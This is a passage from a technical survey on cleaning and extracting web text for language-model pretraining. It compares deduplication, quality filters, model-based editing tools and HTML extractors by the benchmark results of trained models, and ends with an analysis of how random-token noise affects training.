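This gives a 99.4% chance of matching two pages with a similarity of 0.8 and a 76% chance at 0.75, but only 0.04% at 0.5. MinHash is therefore good at finding pages that are nearly the same throughout, including blocks of search-engine text that spammers copy from site to site. It doesn't remove a menu shared by two otherwise different articles.

RefinedWeb next searched for passages of at least 50 tokens that occurred word for word in more than one place, and deleted every copy. MinHash, by contrast, keeps one document from each group of near-copies. Deleting every copy makes sense for a long legal notice, but it is risky for a blog post, such as a soup recipe, that also appears in a monthly archive. If the archive contains three posts of equal length, its similarity to the recipe's own page is only about a third, so MinHash keeps both pages. The passage step could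 then delete the recipe from both, removing it from the corpus.

Deleting passages can also create disjointed text. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that a cut may fall in the middle of a sentence. After small-scale tests, they chose to cut repeated passages rather than keep them and exclude them from the training loss.

### How much each step removes

*Essential-Web v1.0* gives document counts for each step in its pipeline, starting from 101 Common Crawl releases. Some steps ran in parallel, so its developers estimated some removal rates on a subset.

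| Step | Share removed | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 248.4 |
| Exact copies within a crawl | 32.1% | 168.7 |
| Exact copies across crawls | 45.6% | 91.7 |
| Near-copies within a crawl | 23.1% | 70.5 |
| Language filter | 50.8% | 34.8 |
| Quality rules | 32.1% | 23.6 |

Exact copies account for 156.7 billion of the 224.8 billion documents removed, or about 70%. The quality rules removed 11.2 billion, or about 5%, but they ran last and rejected almost a third of the documents that reached them.

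Essential-Web's rules are also looser than Gopher's, allowing repeated ten-word phrases to fill up to half of a page's text instead of a tenth. Pages that a classifier identifies as likely mathematics or web code skip several checks, because equations and programs rarely look like ordinary prose.

Stricter pipelines keep far less of the extracted text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied several published filters to the same random sample of extracted Common Crawl text in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. Gopher's repetition rule alone kept 45.3% of the tokens. A reproduction of RefinedWeb's filters kept 13%, and the full DCLM pipeline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier, kept 2.1%.

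### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier is a small model that learns from examples what good text looks like and scores each document. DCLM's classifier learned from instruction-style data and popular posts on a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple terms, and its developers kept the highest-scoring 10% of documents. FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from a larger language model's ratings of educational value.

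Such a classifier can reject a page of fluent spam that breaks none of Gopher's rules. But it scores the document as a whole and doesn't edit the text, so an excellent article with a cookie notice in the middle will probably get a high score and keep the notice.

Quality scores partly measure topic, so a classifier's training examples also influence which subjects survive filtering. Lucy and colleagues trained classifiers on several reference collections and compared which sites scored highly. Classifiers trained on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia gave high scores to news sites, while one trained on Wikipedia itself gave high scores to sites about universities and film production. Sites for estate agents and home services often scored poorly.

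While building Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues estimated that the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers each recognised only about 10% of the high-quality text. They combined three classifiers and gave each document the highest of its three scores, so a document needed a high score from only one of them.

### Good pages that the rules remove

Gopher's rules also affect some subjects much more than others. Lucy and colleagues grouped websites by the topics of their "About" pages and measured how many sampled pages the rules removed from each group:

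| Type of website | Pages removed |
|---|---|
| Fashion | 47% |
| Furniture and jewellery | 42% |
| Online shops | 40% |
| Food, restaurants and cooking | 32% |
| Law firms | 19% |
| Blogs | 19% |

In each of these groups, the most common reason for removal was length. Many of the pages probably relied on pictures, and a shop page with a photograph and a price gives a language model little to learn from, so the removal rates are not error rates. But a short recipe can be complete and useful, and the rules treat it the same way as the shop page.

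Su and colleagues ran a conventional set of filters, including rules from C4 and Gopher, over pages extracted with jusText. The filters removed 18.1% of the tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly. The reported token counts imply that they also removed about 24% of the remaining text. The filters were therefore only slightly better than chance at separating highly rated text from the rest.

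They therefore stopped applying the rules to documents that their classifiers rated highly. This increased the amount of high-quality text without reducing the accuracy of models trained on it. The result is plausible because a classifier has already rejected most of the pages that the rules target. The rules may still be useful without a classifier.

The value of filtering also depends on how much computing power a developer has. Mohri and colleagues trained models of various sizes on 670 million tokens of unfiltered text and on five filtered versions of it. Filtering helped small models and short training runs, but with enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the unfiltered text than with any filtered version. The filtered sets were much smaller, so a long run had to repeat them many more times.

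The researchers estimate that, with a pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would start to outperform text filtered with RefinedWeb's filters at about 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. This is a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. For now, most developers have good reason to keep filtering.

### Classifying lines with a model

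Having a model judge each line is more precise and could save a good page with a few bad lines. Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025), in *FinerWeb-10BT*, tried this on FineWeb, whose text had already passed through trafilatura and a full set of rules. GPT-4o mini labelled 328,472 lines from 20,000 documents, and after some corrections the researchers counted 14% of the lines as low quality. Navigation made up only 1.0% of all lines, compared with 4.0% for formatting problems and errors, 2.7% for references, and 2.2% for promotion and spam.

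Some of these categories are debatable. The researchers counted program code and bibliographic references as low quality, so their filter would remove text that other developers try hard to preserve.

They then trained a much smaller classifier on the labels and used it to remove either 8% or 25% of a sample of 10 billion tokens. GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, trained on either cleaned version, matched the best HellaSwag score of a model trained on the original sample about 32% sooner. In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. The final scores were only slightly higher, at around 31%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers also haven't yet tested random deletion for comparison, though they plan to, so the experiment is only weak evidence that removing these particular lines helped.

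### Editing text with a model

ProX, the system that Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Every Example*, introduced, goes further and edits documents. A small language model reads the text and writes a short program, which ordinary software then carries out. For the middle of a badly extracted soup page, the program might be:

```
remove_lines(3, 4)
normalize("Read more...", "")
```

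The first command deletes the share buttons and a related post, and the second deletes a stray phrase. Other commands keep a passage unchanged or drop the whole document. Like MinerU-HTML's labels, these commands take little compute to generate and give the model little opportunity to invent text. Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.1% over ten benchmarks.

In *RefineX*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) restricted the commands to deletions. They had a large model clean about five million documents, compared its versions with the originals, and kept only the deletions as training examples for a small model, which therefore cannot add words of its own.

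They also ran one of the few direct comparisons between rules and editing. The scores below are averages over ten benchmarks for models with 750 million parameters. ProX-C is the part of ProX that edits text within documents.

| Rules applied first | No editing | ProX-C | RefineX |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 42.4 | 42.9 |
| Gopher | 41.7 | 42.6 | 43.2 |
| C4 | 42.1 | 42.5 | 42.9 |
| FineWeb | 41.9 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
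| All three | 42.1 | 42.4 | 42.8 |

The rules alone added at most 0.5 points, while RefineX added between 0.7 and 1.5. Once RefineX had edited the text, the choice of earlier rules made little difference. All the models trained on about 20 billion tokens, so the scores don't reflect how much text each method discarded.

The best result, 44.7, came from using RefineX on documents selected by ProX's document filter. It is hard to tell how much the filter contributed, because the scores listed for the filter without editing match the FineWeb row on nine of the ten benchmarks, which looks like a copying error in one of the two rows.

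A newer system, UltraX, can also insert text. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UltraX*, compared it with ProX-C on five corpora, using models with about a billion parameters:

| Corpus | No editing | ProX-C | UltraX | Tokens UltraX removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 45.08 | 45.05 | 46.14 | 8.5% |
| RedPajama-V2 | 43.09 | 43.47 | 43.98 | 19.9% |
| AICC | 41.63 | 42.15 | 42.43 | 33.2% |
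| Ultra-FineWeb | 47.45 | 47.28 | 48.14 | 3.8% |
| FineWeb-ProX-Doc | 46.89 | 47.19 | 47.93 | 3.4% |

UltraX improved the average on every corpus, but only by roughly one point or less. ProX-C removed 12.1% of FineWeb's tokens and made no real difference there, so deleting more text is evidently not enough.

Editing helped most on poor text. When Zhao and colleagues edited only the lower-rated 78.5% of FineWeb, the average score rose from 45.08 to 45.59. Editing only the higher-rated part raised it to 45.36, and a version of UltraX without detailed instructions lowered it to 44.77. This fits the finding in Nemotron-CC that good documents are better left alone.

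Insertion may restore a missing heading, but any quantities it added for a dropped ingredient table would be guesses.

### Why merged pages get through

Merged pages pass most of these steps because each part is fine on its own. The March archive from Hilltop Kitchen is long enough, contains plenty of common words and doesn't repeat itself. Its sentences don't look like menu items or counters, so RefinedWeb's line rules don't remove them. A quality classifier would probably give it a good score if the posts were well written.

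Gopher's limit on ellipses is a partial exception. It can catch a page of search results or shortened posts if at least 30% of the lines end in "...", but it misses an archive of complete posts because their lines don't end that way.

Some rules make merged pages worse. Blog titles rarely end in a full stop, so C4's punctuation rule would delete them and leave this:

```
[...] Stir in the lemon juice at the end, because long boiling turns it bitter.
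We landed late on Friday and took the last tram up the hill. [...]
Wet the stone first, and keep the angle shallow. [...]
```

The original archive at least had headings to show where each post began.

The line classifier in FinerWeb-10BT would not detect the jump either, because it scores each line separately. ProX, RefineX and UltraX process longer stretches of text and might detect a change of subject, but they have no command to split a document into several. They can only keep, delete or replace text, though UltraX can also insert it.

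## Training models on the output of different extractors

A benchmark such as WebMainBench measures how closely an extractor's output matches an annotator's reference text. Developers care more about whether training on that output produces a better language model. Researchers test this by running several extractors over the same raw pages, putting each output through the same filters, and training one model on each result. The models are the same size and train on the same number of tokens, so any difference in their scores should come from the extractor or from chance.

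When the number of training tokens is fixed, an extractor can return half as much text without hurting its result, as long as enough remains to fill the training run. These experiments therefore compare how useful the text is per token, and token yield has to be measured separately.

### WET files against extracted text

Researchers first examined whether running a separate extractor was worthwhile, given that Common Crawl already provides plain text in its WET files. For RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues inspected the WET files, found too much clutter and started from the HTML instead. A year later, the FineWeb team tested the same choice by training one model on WET text and another on trafilatura's output, each for 28 billion tokens. Both datasets were filtered by language but not otherwise cleaned. The model trained on trafilatura's text was clearly better.

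*DataComp-LM* added resiliparse to the comparison. Models of about a billion parameters scored at least 2.5 points higher on CORE when trained on text from either extractor than when trained on WET text. CORE is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. The two extractors did about equally well, and the team chose resiliparse because it ran roughly eight times as fast.

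*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, the most recent of these tests, had similar results. It trained models with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and tested them on nine benchmarks. The model trained on WET text averaged 40.6%, while those trained on the output of resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText averaged between 44.0% and 44.7%.

It is less clear why WET text does worse. In a sample of 900,000 pages, *DataComp-LM* reports an average of 2,824 tokens per page in WET files, 1,329 from resiliparse and 1,179 from trafilatura. If those ratios hold more widely, a model trained on 28 billion tokens of WET text sees only 12 or 13 billion tokens of the text an extractor would have kept. Extra text such as menus may harm what the model learns, or it may only take up about half of the training tokens. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train a model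 on about twice as much WET text and check whether it does as well as a model trained on extracted text.

### Three extractors through one pipeline

Li and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of the extractors themselves. They took the web pages behind DCLM's corpus and extracted them again with resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText. They then put each version through DCLM's full pipeline, including its quality classifier, which they set to keep the top 11% of documents. These are the CORE scores of the resulting models:

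| Extractor | 1 billion parameters, 29 billion tokens | 7 billion parameters, 138 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | 28.5 | 42.6 |
| trafilatura | 29.6 | 41.9 |
| jusText | 29.3 | 41.2 |

Resiliparse came last with the small model and first with the large one, which suggests that the order was due to chance. To check, the researchers trained the small model three times on resiliparse's text and three times on trafilatura's. The mean scores were 28.3 and 28.6, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.0. Two of the trafilatura runs differed by 1.9 points, more than the gap between any two extractors in the table.

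This means that the difference was too small to detect, but three runs per extractor cannot rule one out. The standard error of the difference between the two means is

√(0.7²/3 + 1.0²/3) ≈ 0.7

and with so few runs, a true gap of about two points in either direction would still fit the results. The experiment does make it unlikely that choosing between these two extractors matters as much as moving away from WET files.

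The models scored similarly even though they were trained on very different sets of pages. Of the pages that survived the pipeline with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one.

The lentil soup page from Hilltop Kitchen shows how this can happen. Resiliparse's plain-text version passes Gopher's rules, but jusText's is too short, and trafilatura's may fail because of its Markdown table. In that case, the page is kept only with resiliparse. On another site, resiliparse might include a long menu that triggers the filters, and only jusText's version would be kept. A small change in the text can also move a document across the quality classifier's 11% cutoff.

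Some of the disagreement is an artefact of deduplication. If two pages are near-copies, the pipeline may keep one in resiliparse's version and the other in trafilatura's, and they would count as different pages. But when Li and colleagues pooled the three sets and removed near-copies again, they lost only 7–8% of the tokens, so most of the disagreement seems to be real.

The choice of extractor also affects some websites much more than others. For 7.6% of sites with at least 50 surviving pages, at least four-fifths of those pages survived with only one extractor. A corpus made with a different extractor would contain few pages from those sites.

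### Combining the extractors

Each extractor keeps pages that the others lose, so Li and colleagues' union method runs the whole pipeline separately for each extractor and pools the surviving pages. If several versions of a page survive, it keeps one, chosen either at random or by a fixed order of preference: resiliparse, then trafilatura, then jusText.

The table shows results for the fixed order, from 7-billion-parameter models trained on 276 billion tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and guessing scores about 25%.

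| Dataset | Share kept by the classifier | Tokens available | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | 11% | 386 billion | 47.4 | 52.9 |
| resiliparse | 18% | 650 billion | 47.1 | 47.4 |
| Union | 11% | 565 billion | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| Union | 11% for resiliparse, 15% for the others | 662 billion | 47.6 | 50.8 |

The largest union has 71% more tokens than resiliparse alone, or 58% more after another round of deduplication. Combining the extractors adds 46% with the classifier's threshold unchanged, and the rest comes from accepting lower-rated documents from trafilatura and jusText.

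A developer could also get more text by lowering the threshold for resiliparse alone, as in the second row. This yields nearly the same amount of text as the largest union and a similar CORE score, but the MMLU score is 3.4 points lower. The union therefore looks like the better way to get more text, although each row is a single run and the researchers did not measure the noise at this size.

Extra text was unnecessary for the models in the table, because even the smallest dataset was larger than the training run. To test the effect of a text shortage, Li and colleagues trained smaller models for longer on shrinking shares of the original pool. With the full pool, the model trained on resiliparse's text went through it 3.6 times and scored 33.9, while the union models scored between 33.7 and 34.4. With a quarter of the pool, the resiliparse model went through its text 15 times and scored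 30.8, while the best union models went through theirs about nine times and scored 33.5.

The gain of 2.7 points is larger than any difference between single extractors in the main comparison. The union offers little to a developer with plenty of text, and it requires extracting every page three times, once with the slow trafilatura. But it may help a developer who has used up the available web text much more than a careful choice of one extractor would. Li and colleagues do not claim that three is the best number of extractors, and one that works very differently, such as a neural extractor, might add more pages than another rule-based one.

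### Results before filtering

Gowtham, Rupesh and their co-workers have run two comparisons with the same nine benchmarks:

| Extractor | Blu-WERP: 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | FLUX: 530 million parameters, 10.6 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| jusText | 44.7 | not tested |
| trafilatura | 44.3 | 43.3 |
| Apex | not tested | 41.2 |
| resiliparse | 44.0 | 40.9 |

In Blu-WERP, the models trained on the three extractors' output scored within 0.7 points of one another. In FLUX, Gowtham and colleagues found a gap of 2.4 points between trafilatura and resiliparse, much larger than the gap Li and colleagues measured after DCLM's full pipeline.

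One possible reason is that FLUX compared the extractors before applying the heuristic filters. Trafilatura removes more clutter during extraction, but filters can remove much of the same clutter later. In a separate FLUX test, a standard set of document filters raised the average score by 2.5 points, about the size of trafilatura's lead. The team also reports that Blu-WERP's text was better than DCLM's immediately after extraction, but that most of this advantage disappeared after both pipelines applied their heuristic filters.

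The retention figures in Blu-WERP fit this explanation. Its filters removed 81% of the tokens from resiliparse's output, 57% from trafilatura's and 50% from jusText's. jusText's figure is low partly because its stopword test had already removed many non-English pages, but this doesn't apply to the other two. The percentages are shares of each tool's own output, so they are a better measure of how much the filters rejected than of how much text was left.

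However, Blu-WERP also compared the extractors with deduplication but no heuristic filters, and found trafilatura only 0.3 points ahead of resiliparse. All of these scores come from single runs, so noise could account for much of the disagreement.

Su and colleagues chose jusText for Nemotron-CC because of its yield, but only after judging it as good as trafilatura. Gowtham and colleagues adopted Apex even though trafilatura scored two points higher, because trafilatura was much slower and returned a third fewer English tokens. They may have found the lower score acceptable because their later filters, deduplication and classifier raised the average from 41.2 to 48.2.

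### Tables

General benchmarks hardly test whether a model can read a table. Li and colleagues therefore collected pages with large, regular data tables and used a classifier to discard pages such as clothing size charts and forum listings. They selected the pages from the HTML, before any extraction, so all three extractors worked on the same set. Resiliparse extracted 62 billion tokens from these pages, trafilatura 59 billion and jusText 21 billion.

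They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on mixtures of this text and DCLM's ordinary web text. They tested the models on WikiTableQuestions, where a model answers questions about tables from Wikipedia. A similar question about the ingredient table from Hilltop Kitchen might be "How many onions does soup for four need?"

| Share of table pages in training | resiliparse | trafilatura | jusText |
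|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 11.9 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 12.4 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

A model trained on twice as many tokens, but none of these pages, scored 1.1. The poor result for jusText is unsurprising because it usually removes tables altogether. Training on more pages without their tables did not improve the score.

Trafilatura's result is more surprising. The test has only 100 questions, each with the table written in seven formats, so small differences mean little, but resiliparse beat trafilatura by about eight or nine points in all three mixtures. Based on the WebMainBench results, we would expect the opposite. Ma and colleagues gave resiliparse 0.02 and trafilatura 0.34 on TEDS, the measure of table structure.

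Part of the explanation is that TEDS rewards a table's grid, which a language model may not need. Suppose an extractor returned the right grid for the ingredient table but left all 12 cells empty. Filling them would take 12 edits in a tree of 17 nodes, so the score would be 1 − 12/17, or 0.29. Resiliparse's version contains every quantity but would score close to zero because it has no grid. A model can still learn from lines such as "Red lentils 100 g 200 g" that the first quantity in a row belongs to the first serving size.

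Trafilatura sometimes loses the contents of table cells. On a fan site's page about a Pokémon, a table listed its moves with their types and strengths. Li and colleagues found that resiliparse ran some of the columns together, so that a strength of 80 became "08080", while trafilatura lost most of the contents. On the other pages they show, trafilatura kept the tables and wrote them in Markdown. The two tools also returned similar amounts of text from the table pages, so lost cells may not account for the whole gap.

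The Markdown format is another possible cause. Li and colleagues point to Meta's finding that Markdown markers can harm models trained mostly on web text. The resiliparse model did better than the trafilatura model even when the test tables were in Markdown, so the gap was not due to the test favouring the format a model saw in training. When trafilatura extracted both parts of an even mixture, the score was 2.7, slightly lower than before, so the problem was not a clash with the rest of the training text, which had come from resiliparse.

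The tools may also treat the text around a table differently, and the researchers could not separate these causes. A simple test would be to rewrite the table cells in resiliparse's output as Markdown and train another model on the result. If its score fell to about 4, the format would be the cause. If it stayed near 12, lost content or the surrounding text would be the more likely cause.

All of these scores are low. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters and far more training, scored 29.3, while DCLM's own 7-billion-parameter model scored 5.0. The two models are about equal on general language benchmarks, so the DCLM model's large weakness with tables was not visible in those results. Li and colleagues repeated the last phase of the DCLM model's training with 20% of the text coming from table pages extracted with resiliparse, then averaged the new weights with the old ones to protect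 the model's other skills. This raised its table score to 22.4, closing 72% of the gap to Llama 3, while its CORE score fell by only 0.3 points.

### Program code

Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment on web pages that mix code with explanation, such as tutorials and documentation. A quarter of each model's training text was ordinary source code. Another quarter came from these pages, except in the last row below. Some models trained from scratch. Others started from a DCLM model that had already trained on two trillion tokens, then trained on the new mixture for the last 200 billion. In the test, HumanEval, models write short functions from descriptions, here in five programming languages.

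| Extractor for the code pages | New mixture at the end of a long run | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | 25.0 | 18.1 |
| trafilatura | 24.0 | 18.6 |
| jusText | 21.4 | 16.1 |
| No code pages | 22.5 | 18.9 |

jusText came last in both settings. It tends to remove the code and keep the explanation, so its version of one blog post refers to "the above code" when there is no code above. In both settings, ordinary web text was a better use of that quarter of the training budget.

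Resiliparse scored higher overall in the longer run and trafilatura in the other, by at most one point each time. Li and colleagues suggest that resiliparse's lead may come from preserving line breaks and indentation in code, which trafilatura often strips. The results for individual programming languages don't fit this explanation well. Indentation matters most in Python, yet the trafilatura models scored higher in Python in both settings, by 28.0 to 26.7 and by 23.2 to 20.5. Resiliparse's clearest lead was in C++, where a program works the same without indentation.

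A likely reason for the small effect is that every model also trained on properly formatted source code and could learn indentation from it. An extractor's errors may matter less when models can learn the same skill from undamaged examples elsewhere in the training data. In these experiments, the models had no such second source for tables, apart from whatever ordinary web pages contained.

### MinerU-HTML against trafilatura

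The experiments so far compared tools with fixed rules. Ma and colleagues tested whether MinerU-HTML, which uses a small language model to choose blocks, would produce better training text. They extracted two 2023 Common Crawl releases with MinerU-HTML to make a dataset called AICC, and extracted the same releases with trafilatura to make one called TfCC.

Both versions went through the same steps: removal of exact copies, a language filter, Gopher's quality rules, blocklists for unsafe pages, and removal of near-copies. This left 372 billion tokens in AICC and 317 billion in TfCC. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 62 billion tokens of each and tested both on 13 benchmarks:

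| Benchmarks | AICC | TfCC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 47.54% | 45.61% | 1.93 |
| Reasoning | 59.83% | 59.34% | 0.49 |
| Reading comprehension | 42.37% | 42.02% | 0.35 |
| All 13 | 50.82% | 49.74% | 1.08 |

An overall gain of 1.08 points is about the size of the noise that Li and colleagues found, though the models and benchmarks differ. The researchers tested both models 15 times during training, and AICC was ahead in 14 of those tests. But its lead ranged from −0.04 to 1.87 points and averaged 0.66. Near the end, AICC's score went from 50.43% to 49.61% and then to 50.64% in consecutive tests, swings almost as large as the final lead.

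A steady lead is better evidence than one final score, but all 15 tests compare the same two runs, so a lucky start or document order could affect many of them. MinerU-HTML probably did improve the training text slightly, raising scores by about half a point to one point. Liu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the first, report exactly the same final scores, so theirs appears to be the same experiment rather than a replication.

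Ma and colleagues attribute the whole gain to extraction quality, because the filtering was identical. But several things changed together with the extractor:

- AICC is in Markdown, with marked headings, code blocks and formulas.
- Its documents are 1.16 times as long as TfCC's on average. With the same number of training tokens, the AICC model therefore saw roughly 14% fewer documents, but more of each.
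- The filters probably kept different pages. Li and colleagues' results show that identical filters can select very different pages when the extractor changes.

All three follow from the choice of extractor, so the practical conclusion that AICC was the slightly better corpus still holds, but they make it hard to tell what helped. If Markdown is harmful, for example, MinerU-HTML's choice of blocks might help more than the difference in scores indicates.

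Ma and colleagues also asked a language model, DeepSeek-Chat-V3, to compare the two extractions on 10,000 pages. After they adjusted for how common each difference in length was, it preferred AICC's version in 72% of cases. The model tended to prefer the longer version, choosing AICC's in 75–98% of comparisons when it was longer and trafilatura's in 51–92% when AICC's was shorter. The longer version may usually have been more complete, but language models can also favour long answers simply because they are long, so this is weak evidence that the extra text was useful.

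The researchers also emphasize AICC's 5.69-point lead over FineWeb on reading comprehension, which they take as a sign that preserving a document's structure helps a model follow long texts. But TfCC led FineWeb by 5.34 points, and both were extracted with trafilatura. Nearly all of the gain must therefore have another cause, such as the choice of crawls or filters.

### Fidelity and training value

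An extractor with a low fidelity score sometimes produced the better training text, most clearly in the results for tables. The next table lists the WebMainBench scores that Liu and colleagues report beside results from training.

| Extractor | WebMainBench F1 | CORE, 7 billion parameters | Blu-WERP average | WikiTableQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trafilatura | 0.640 | 41.9 | 44.3 | 3.7 |
| resiliparse | 0.629 | 42.6 | 44.0 | 11.9 |
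| jusText | 0.478 | 41.2 | 44.7 | 1.6 |

jusText has by far the lowest fidelity. On general benchmarks, however, its models did about as well as the others, and in Blu-WERP they came first. Li and colleagues note the same mismatch in older work: Bevendorff and colleagues rated trafilatura well above jusText, but the two performed similarly in Nemotron-CC.

Extraction failures that lower a fidelity benchmark score can have little effect on a trained model. If jusText drops most of an article, it scores very low on that page, and the benchmark includes that score in its average. In a training pipeline, the filters would probably remove the remaining fragment for being too short. The model would then train on another page and be hardly worse off, since there are billions to choose from.

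Losing content therefore mainly reduces the number of training tokens, as long as text is plentiful and the losses are spread across many kinds of page. In Li and colleagues' pipeline, jusText kept 36% fewer tokens than resiliparse. This was slightly too few for the training runs, so some text had to be repeated, but the resulting models still scored about as well as the others. Lost content has a visible effect on scores when text is much scarcer, as in the experiments with a quarter of the pool, or when an extractor always drops the same kind of content. If it drops every table, for example, adding more pages from the same extractor won't teach a model to read tables.

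Leaked boilerplate should behave differently, because a page can pass the filters with its menu still in the text. This may be why WET text, which keeps almost all of a page's boilerplate along with its content, did worse than the output of any extractor. Overall F1 treats the two kinds of error alike. A developer with plenty of raw pages might do better to give precision more weight and check separately that tables, code and formulas are kept in some readable form.

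Fidelity scores still have some value. MinerU-HTML had the best fidelity, and the model trained on its text did slightly better than the one trained on trafilatura's. But Ma and colleagues measured an 18-point lead on WebMainBench and a gain of only about one point in training. There are too few extractors and too many single runs to tell how well fidelity predicts training value in general, but it seems nearly useless for choosing between two tools whose scores are a few points apart.

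### Model size and benchmarks

Most of these models are very small by current standards. The largest one trained from scratch had seven billion parameters and was trained on 276 billion tokens, compared with about six trillion for Olmo 3. Small models are necessary because each comparison requires training several, but the results may change with scale. Mohri and colleagues found that larger models and longer runs benefit less from filtering and are harmed more by repeated data. If the same holds for extraction, clean text will matter less and token yield more as models grow. That would favour resiliparse, or a union of extractors, over a strict tool such as jusText.

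Run-to-run variation is also poorly understood for larger models. Because of the cost, Li and colleagues repeated runs for only two extractors, using their smallest model. They say they could not fully assess the variation in their 7-billion-parameter results. FLUX reports one run per setting, so the same caution applies to its results.

A larger gap is that these benchmarks don't test longer generated text. MMLU and the nine benchmarks in Blu-WERP and FLUX are multiple-choice tests, on which a model only needs to give the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. The table questions require short answers, and HumanEval requires short functions. A model might learn from leaked related-posts lists to drift from a recipe into a list of travel articles. It could still answer a science question correctly, and it would lose no points on these benchmarks for the drift.

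LAMBADA, one of the reading benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used, is the closest of these tests to a test of coherence. Models must predict the last word of a passage, which requires the context of the whole passage and not just the final sentence. LAMBADA therefore measures whether a model can use a coherent passage. Of the benchmark groups, reading showed the smallest difference between the two extractors, at 0.35 points. None of these experiments had the models write several paragraphs to check whether they stayed on the subject.

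## How much noise a language model can absorb in training

WET files contain about twice as much text as an extractor returns from the same pages, yet models trained on them score only a few points lower on benchmarks. One reason is that each prediction depends on the preceding text, so a model can learn how menus continue without predicting a menu halfway through a recipe. This helps less when the preceding text doesn't indicate that noise is coming, and noise still uses up training time and storage capacity.

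### A mixture of clean text and noise

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, describe noisy training data with a contamination model from statistics. If a share α of the data is noise, then

P_mix(x, w) = α · P_noise(x, w) + (1 − α) · P_clean(x, w)

where P(x, w) is the probability of drawing the prefix x followed by the token w.

Training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data. The best possible prediction after x is therefore the share of cases in which w comes next:

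P_mix(w | x) = [α · P_noise(x, w) + (1 − α) · P_clean(x, w)] / [α · P_noise(x) + (1 − α) · P_clean(x)]

If the prefix x never occurs in the noise, both noise terms are zero and the factor (1 − α) cancels. This leaves P_clean(x, w) / P_clean(x), the best prediction for clean text alone. The best prediction after x is therefore the same at 1% noise as at 50%.

Random tokens can match the start of a real sentence by chance, so the general case needs a weight λ, the probability that a text beginning with x is noise:

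P_mix(w | x) = (1 − λ) · P_clean(w | x) + λ · P_noise(w | x)

λ = α · P_noise(x) / [α · P_noise(x) + (1 − α) · P_clean(x)]

Take a training set with 5% noise, in which each noise token is a random draw from a vocabulary of 50,256. A clean document begins "Stir in the lemon juice". With invented but plausible probabilities for the clean text, and one token per word, λ falls like this:

| Prefix | Probability of its last token in clean text | Chance that the text is noise |
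|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | | 1 in 20 |
| Stir | 0.0001 | 1 in 96 |
| Stir in | 0.2 | 1 in 960,000 |
| Stir in the | 0.3 | 1 in 14 billion |

The noise raises the best possible loss by about 0.04 on the first token and 0.01 on the second. From the third token on, the effect is negligible.

A real model has limited capacity, and might give up some accuracy on clean text to fit the noise better. Ru and colleagues analyse this trade as well. Let p_c and p_n be the typical probabilities that a model trained on clean text gives to the next token in clean text and in noise. Suppose that lowering p_c by a small amount ε raises p_n by only ε/k. The trade then doesn't pay as long as

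α ≤ k · p_n / (p_c + k · p_n)

With a clean loss of 2.9, p_c is about 0.055, and for uniform noise p_n is 1/50,256. At 5% noise, the condition holds if k is at least 146. Ru and colleagues argue that k is large for random noise, because accepting much worse predictions on clean text would hardly improve a model's predictions of random tokens.

### Random tokens in the training data

Researchers trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of about eight billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit. They added random tokens amounting to 1%, 5% or 20% of the data, making about 100 of the tokens more frequent than the rest to imitate real garbled text. On clean text, 5% noise raised the loss by 0.2%, and 20% noise raised it by about 1%. A larger model with 774 million parameters reached a final loss of 2.83 with 5% noise and 2.82 without noise.

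These were favourable conditions. The researchers appended the noise to the end of the dataset, so almost no training window mixed it with clean text. Training also covered the data roughly 25 times, so the model still saw plenty of clean text.

They then tried 5% Gaussian noise, in which the tokens' ID numbers follow a bell curve. Most of these tokens come from a band of about 2,000 IDs, so a model can at least learn which tokens to expect. The best achievable loss on this noise is about 7.6, compared with 10.8 for uniform noise. The theory predicts that noise with a higher p_n does less harm to predictions on clean text, and the Gaussian noise did raise the loss on clean text less than the uniform noise did.

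The results on downstream tasks were different. Ru and colleagues froze each model and trained a small classifier on its internal features for four tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. These are the average accuracies:

| Noise in training | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.16% | 71.02% |
| 1% random | 71.28% | 71.55% |
| 5% random | 71.13% | 70.93% |
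| 20% random | 71.26% | 71.26% |
| 5% Gaussian | 69.78% | 71.08% |

In these averages, only Gaussian noise reduced downstream accuracy, and only with the linear classifier, although the researchers warn that random noise may do so. The neural network recovered the lost accuracy, so the information was probably still in the features but harder for a linear classifier to use. The experiment supports the researchers' more general point that a lower loss on clean text doesn't guarantee better features.

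Noise does more harm when it replaces clean text. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced a share of the training sequences from C4 with random tokens and kept the number of training steps fixed. As a remedy, they tested pre-pre-training, in which a model first trains briefly on artificial sequences. The table shows the loss on clean text for models with 160 million parameters, averaged over three runs.

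| Noise | 10,000 steps | 20,000 steps | 10,000 steps after pre-pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
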